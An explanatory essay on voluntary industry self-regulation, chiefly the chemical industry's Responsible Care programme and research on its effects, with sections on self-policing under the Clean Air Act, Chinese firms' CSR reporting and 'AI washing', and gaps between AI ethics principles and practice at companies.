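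Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes required certain practices but did not set specific targets. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had not expelled anyone by the time of King and Lenox's study.

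Even so, the American version was fairly strict by international standards. According to *Voluntary Codes*, chemical companies in many other countries could belong to the national association without joining the programme.

Supporters thought the programme could work without penalties. Chief executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, managers might come to share the values in the codes, and companies could learn cheaper ways to cut waste at the association's workshops. Sceptics expected polluters to join to hide their poor records, because membership made clean and dirty companies look alike.

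### Members and non-members

Researchers have since measured the programme's effects on both pollution and accidents.

| Outcome and period | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution, 1987–1996 | 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 firms | Members improved no faster than others, and more slowly in some models |
| Pollution, 1988–2001 | 3,278 plants of 1,759 firms | Membership raised pollution by 15.9% |
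| Accidents, 1988–2001 | 2,963 plants of 1,867 firms | Membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 0.66 by another method |
| Pollution before and after compulsory certification, 1996–2010 | 821 plants | Certification had no detectable effect |
| Accidents before and after compulsory certification, 1996–2010 | 1,136 facilities of 566 firms | Certification had no detectable effect |

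In the study in the first row, King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's reported emissions with their estimate of what was normal for its size and product. Members tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and dirtier than normal for their line of business.

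After 1990, non-members sped up their yearly emission cuts by about 11 percentage points, while members sped up by less than two. When King and Lenox compared individual facilities instead of whole firms, the figures were about 13 and six. Measured against others in the same line of business, members also improved significantly more slowly than non-members in some of their models. That difference became statistically unreliable when they controlled for lasting differences between firms, a test that relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped members than that it had made them worse.

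Comparing members with non-members could miss an effect on the whole industry. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, it improved the conduct of companies that had made no commitment. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

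The second study dealt more directly with the problem that firms chose whether to join. Its economists used factors that helped predict membership and that they assumed did not themselves affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, at a time when plants in the sample were cutting theirs by 4 per cent a year. The estimate could be unreliable if that assumption is wrong, for instance if long-standing members had older and dirtier plants for reasons the researchers couldn't measure.

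The same economists found that the programme reduced accidents, by 69 per cent in their main estimate. When they matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was less than a quarter as large, but still worth an estimated $180 million a year in avoided losses. A company's own interests may explain why the results for accidents and emissions differ. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and stops production, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. Accidents like Bhopal had also done the most damage to the industry's reputation. A commitment without penalties may work best when it helps managers do something that already benefits the company.

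### After certification became compulsory

The association announced an overhaul in 2002. That October, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's research, and the industry replied that a modern management system had already replaced the old codes. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, outsiders' lack of support for the programme led to calls for independent oversight, and members argued intensely over whether to accept it. They did, and outside certification became compulsory in 2005.

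Third-party certification seems to have made little difference to how members of voluntary programmes behaved. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared changes in emissions at members' plants with changes at other plants. If emissions fell by 30 per cent in both groups, for example, the members' improvement could not be attributed to certification. Vidovic and colleagues found no discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found the same for the number and severity of accidents.

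The auditors' task probably explains part of this. They certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the programme set no limit on emissions. A company with complete procedures but unambitious goals could pass, which would be a means-ends gap. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, measured the smoke itself. If membership had already prevented many accidents, certification may also have had fewer left to prevent. An average can also hide gains at some plants.

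The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. It also reports that since 2017 members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45 per cent, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 per cent. The number of facilities reporting those pollutants grew by 14 per cent over the same period, so individual plants did not necessarily emit more. Without figures for non-members, it is unclear whether the programme caused either change.

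King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. Joseph Rees, whose research they cite, considered the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could inspect the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. The regulator thus backed the institute's expertise with a penalty that members could not vote to remove. Nuclear operators were also fewer than chemical companies and faced less commercial competition, so the regulator's role may not explain all of the difference.

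In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that effective programmes rely on outside coercion and impartial evaluation. He also cites a federal report that said his work with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The studies of certification suggest that Responsible Care gained an outside evaluator without much outside coercion.

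### Who follows through on self-policing

Coercion can come from routine inspections or from a threat aimed at one company, and the two may have different effects. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised the Environmental Protection Agency to look for, report and correct their own violations.

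Facilities were more likely to keep this promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. A plant manager who volunteers under threat may do only enough to make the threat go away. Similarly, FIFA's warning to Iran in 2019 opened one match to women but not the rest. But plants that volunteer without being threatened may be more willing to begin with, so the finding doesn't show that a regulator could improve a reluctant company by withdrawing its threats.

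Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. A companion paper by Toffel and Short, summarised in strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, found that self-policing could help firms with good records but was unlikely to improve those with a history of violations. This is awkward for bodies that impose commitments, because they usually want them most from the organisations that have behaved worst. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on an organisation's sense of obligation but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

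### Chinese firms, the state and the banks

The Chinese government has encouraged companies to publish reports on their social responsibility in areas such as charity and the environment. Marquis and Qian (2014), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China*, examined all such reports from about 1,600 listed firms between 2006 and 2009. Dependence on the state helped explain which firms published a report. Whether real activity lay behind the report depended more on the risk that officials would monitor the firm, for example because it had close ties to the bureaucracy or operated in a region with well-developed government institutions.

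In the model of display and real change, dependence raises the reward (R) and monitoring raises the chance of exposure (p). A government can get more reports by favouring the firms that publish them, but to get the conduct the reports describe, it also has to check what firms do.

Lenders can do some of that checking. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, studied listed Chinese firms that talked about AI in their annual reports far more than their AI patents seemed to justify. They call this "AI washing". Earlier research had found that it made bank loans easier to get. Firms with a wide gap between talk and patents were also more likely to receive government innovation subsidies and to be caught breaking regulations later.

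In 2021 China's 14th Five-Year Plan put AI first among seven priorities in frontier science. The plan set no penalty for exaggeration, but Xu and colleagues argue that it gave lenders a stronger reason to find out which firms really had the technology. Using data from 2015 to 2024, they compared firms that had habitually overstated their AI work before the plan with firms that had not. After the plan, the overstaters' borrowing costs rose by 0.125 to 0.193 percentage points relative to the others, or 125,000 to 193,000 yuan a year on debts of 100 million yuan. The increase is noticeable because the average borrowing cost in the sample was only 1.69 per cent.

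The overstaters had been borrowing more cheaply than honest firms, and the increase in their borrowing costs removed most of that advantage. The increase was larger for firms that financial analysts followed closely and smaller for firms located near their banks or tied closely to suppliers and customers. Regulatory inquiries and violations did not make it significantly larger, so Xu and colleagues attribute it to lenders rather than regulators.

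The study is a preprint, and its measure can wrongly flag honest firms, since a retailer that buys its AI from someone else may talk about it truthfully and never file a patent. The later violations suggest that many of the firms were exaggerating, but they don't prove it in any single case. The loan prices also don't show that lenders examined patents. Genuine AI developers may have become more attractive borrowers after the plan, which would also have narrowed the gap. A firm that loses cheap credit has a reason to stop exaggerating, but it can do so as easily by talking less about AI as by developing more of it.

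### How display can turn into practice

Even a commitment made for show can bring in people and produce documents that later change what an organisation does. The Responsible Care codes required companies to employ certain specialists. Suppose a company hires a pollution manager only because the codes require one. The manager learns where the plant's waste comes from, meets colleagues from better-run companies and has a professional reputation to protect. When the chief executive has to sign the yearly assessment, the manager is the person who can explain what the signature means. Human rights institutions founded for show can gain influence in much the same way.

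How much a specialist can change conduct depends on the resources and support they have. Nash and a colleague studied 16 chemical facilities in 1995 and found, according to King and Lenox, that Responsible Care had the most influence on firms that already had some environmental programme. This fits Short and Toffel's finding about firms with poor compliance records. A newly hired manager with no budget and no allies may do little more than fill in the forms.

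A published commitment also gives people something to cite. An engineer who thinks a launch is premature can say that it breaks the company's own policy, which is safer than saying the boss is wrong. Outsiders can do the same, as migrant workers in Qatar did when they took cases to the ILO's office in Doha. But the commitment has to be precise enough for people to show that it was broken, and a promise of "ongoing reduction" is too vague for that.

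Courts can make the text of a commitment binding, as the Court of Arbitration for Sport did with the condition that Russia's anti-doping agency accepted in 2018. But a court may punish a broken promise without obtaining what was promised. A company can also use its commitments as a defence. King and Lenox note that after an accident, a member of Responsible Care could cite the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and was not negligent. A commitment may therefore help the company rather than the injured if the court considers only what the company signed and not what it did.

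### Sincere staff and overruled staff

Specialists and texts can fail to change anything even when staff believe in the commitment. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems meant to detect or prevent human trafficking. They chose this field partly because the people in it share a strong social purpose, so greed or indifference could not easily explain why principles are not put into practice.

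Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that such gaps often arise because institutions lead the people who work in them to recognise some problems as ethical and not others. An investigator looks for evidence that will support a prosecution, a support worker thinks first of a victim's safety, and a compliance officer thinks of a company's liability. A developer may treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking because the data are available. The same features appear in advertisements by people who sell sex by choice, so the system may expose them to surveillance. The developer can see the choice of features as a technical decision, and it may never reach an ethics review. Do-Ngoc and Carmel want institutions to bring affected people's knowledge into design, which urging developers to follow principles or policing those principles more strictly would not do.

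Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, gives a different account of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. In his view, staff at such companies do recognise ethical and safety problems, but lose the power to act on them as competition grows. Reviewers become advisers who can't stop a release, shorter schedules leave them too little time, and responsibility is spread across legal, engineering and policy teams. The review still exists, and the company can advertise it. His examples include the departure of prominent ethics researchers from Google and safety-related resignations at OpenAI.

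Neither study shows how common its explanation is. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what 14 people said about their own work, and people tend to describe themselves as sincere. Frimpong used public documents about four companies already known for such disputes. Without comparing them with similar companies under less competitive pressure, he can't show that competition caused what he describes. Both explanations could also be right about the same company, if staff overlook one danger and managers overrule them on another.

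The two explanations predict different records. If Frimpong is right about a decision, there should be emails or minutes in which someone objected and was overruled. If Do-Ngoc and Carmel are right, there may be no objection to find, because nobody saw a problem. A safety officer with the authority to delay a launch would help in the first case but not in the second, where the officer might approve the launch in good faith.

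### When display lowers the pressure

A commitment can also make real change less likely, because the people who demanded it relax. King and Lenox thought that when a polluter joined Responsible Care, critics might turn to companies outside it, leaving the new member with less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment. The estimated 15.9 per cent rise in pollution is consistent with this, but the study behind that estimate measured emissions, not pressure from critics.

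Members of a trade association face a similar temptation to improve their reputation without changing their conduct. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch suffer directly if the fish run out. Chemical companies, however, joined forces to protect their reputation, as King and Lenox observe, and they can do that by improving public opinion while polluting the air as much as before. Scholars whom Frimpong cites make the same point about voluntary AI ethics frameworks, and critics of the White House pledges similarly feared that promises would displace law.

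American law came to require most of what the chemical industry had promised under Responsible Care. According to Quality Digest, 87 per cent of the programme went beyond what regulations required in 1988, but only 25 per cent did by 2002. Lawmakers and regulators might have acted sooner without the programme, or they might have found it easier to require practices that large companies had already accepted. Either way, by 2002 a company that fully complied with Responsible Care was mostly doing what the law already required.
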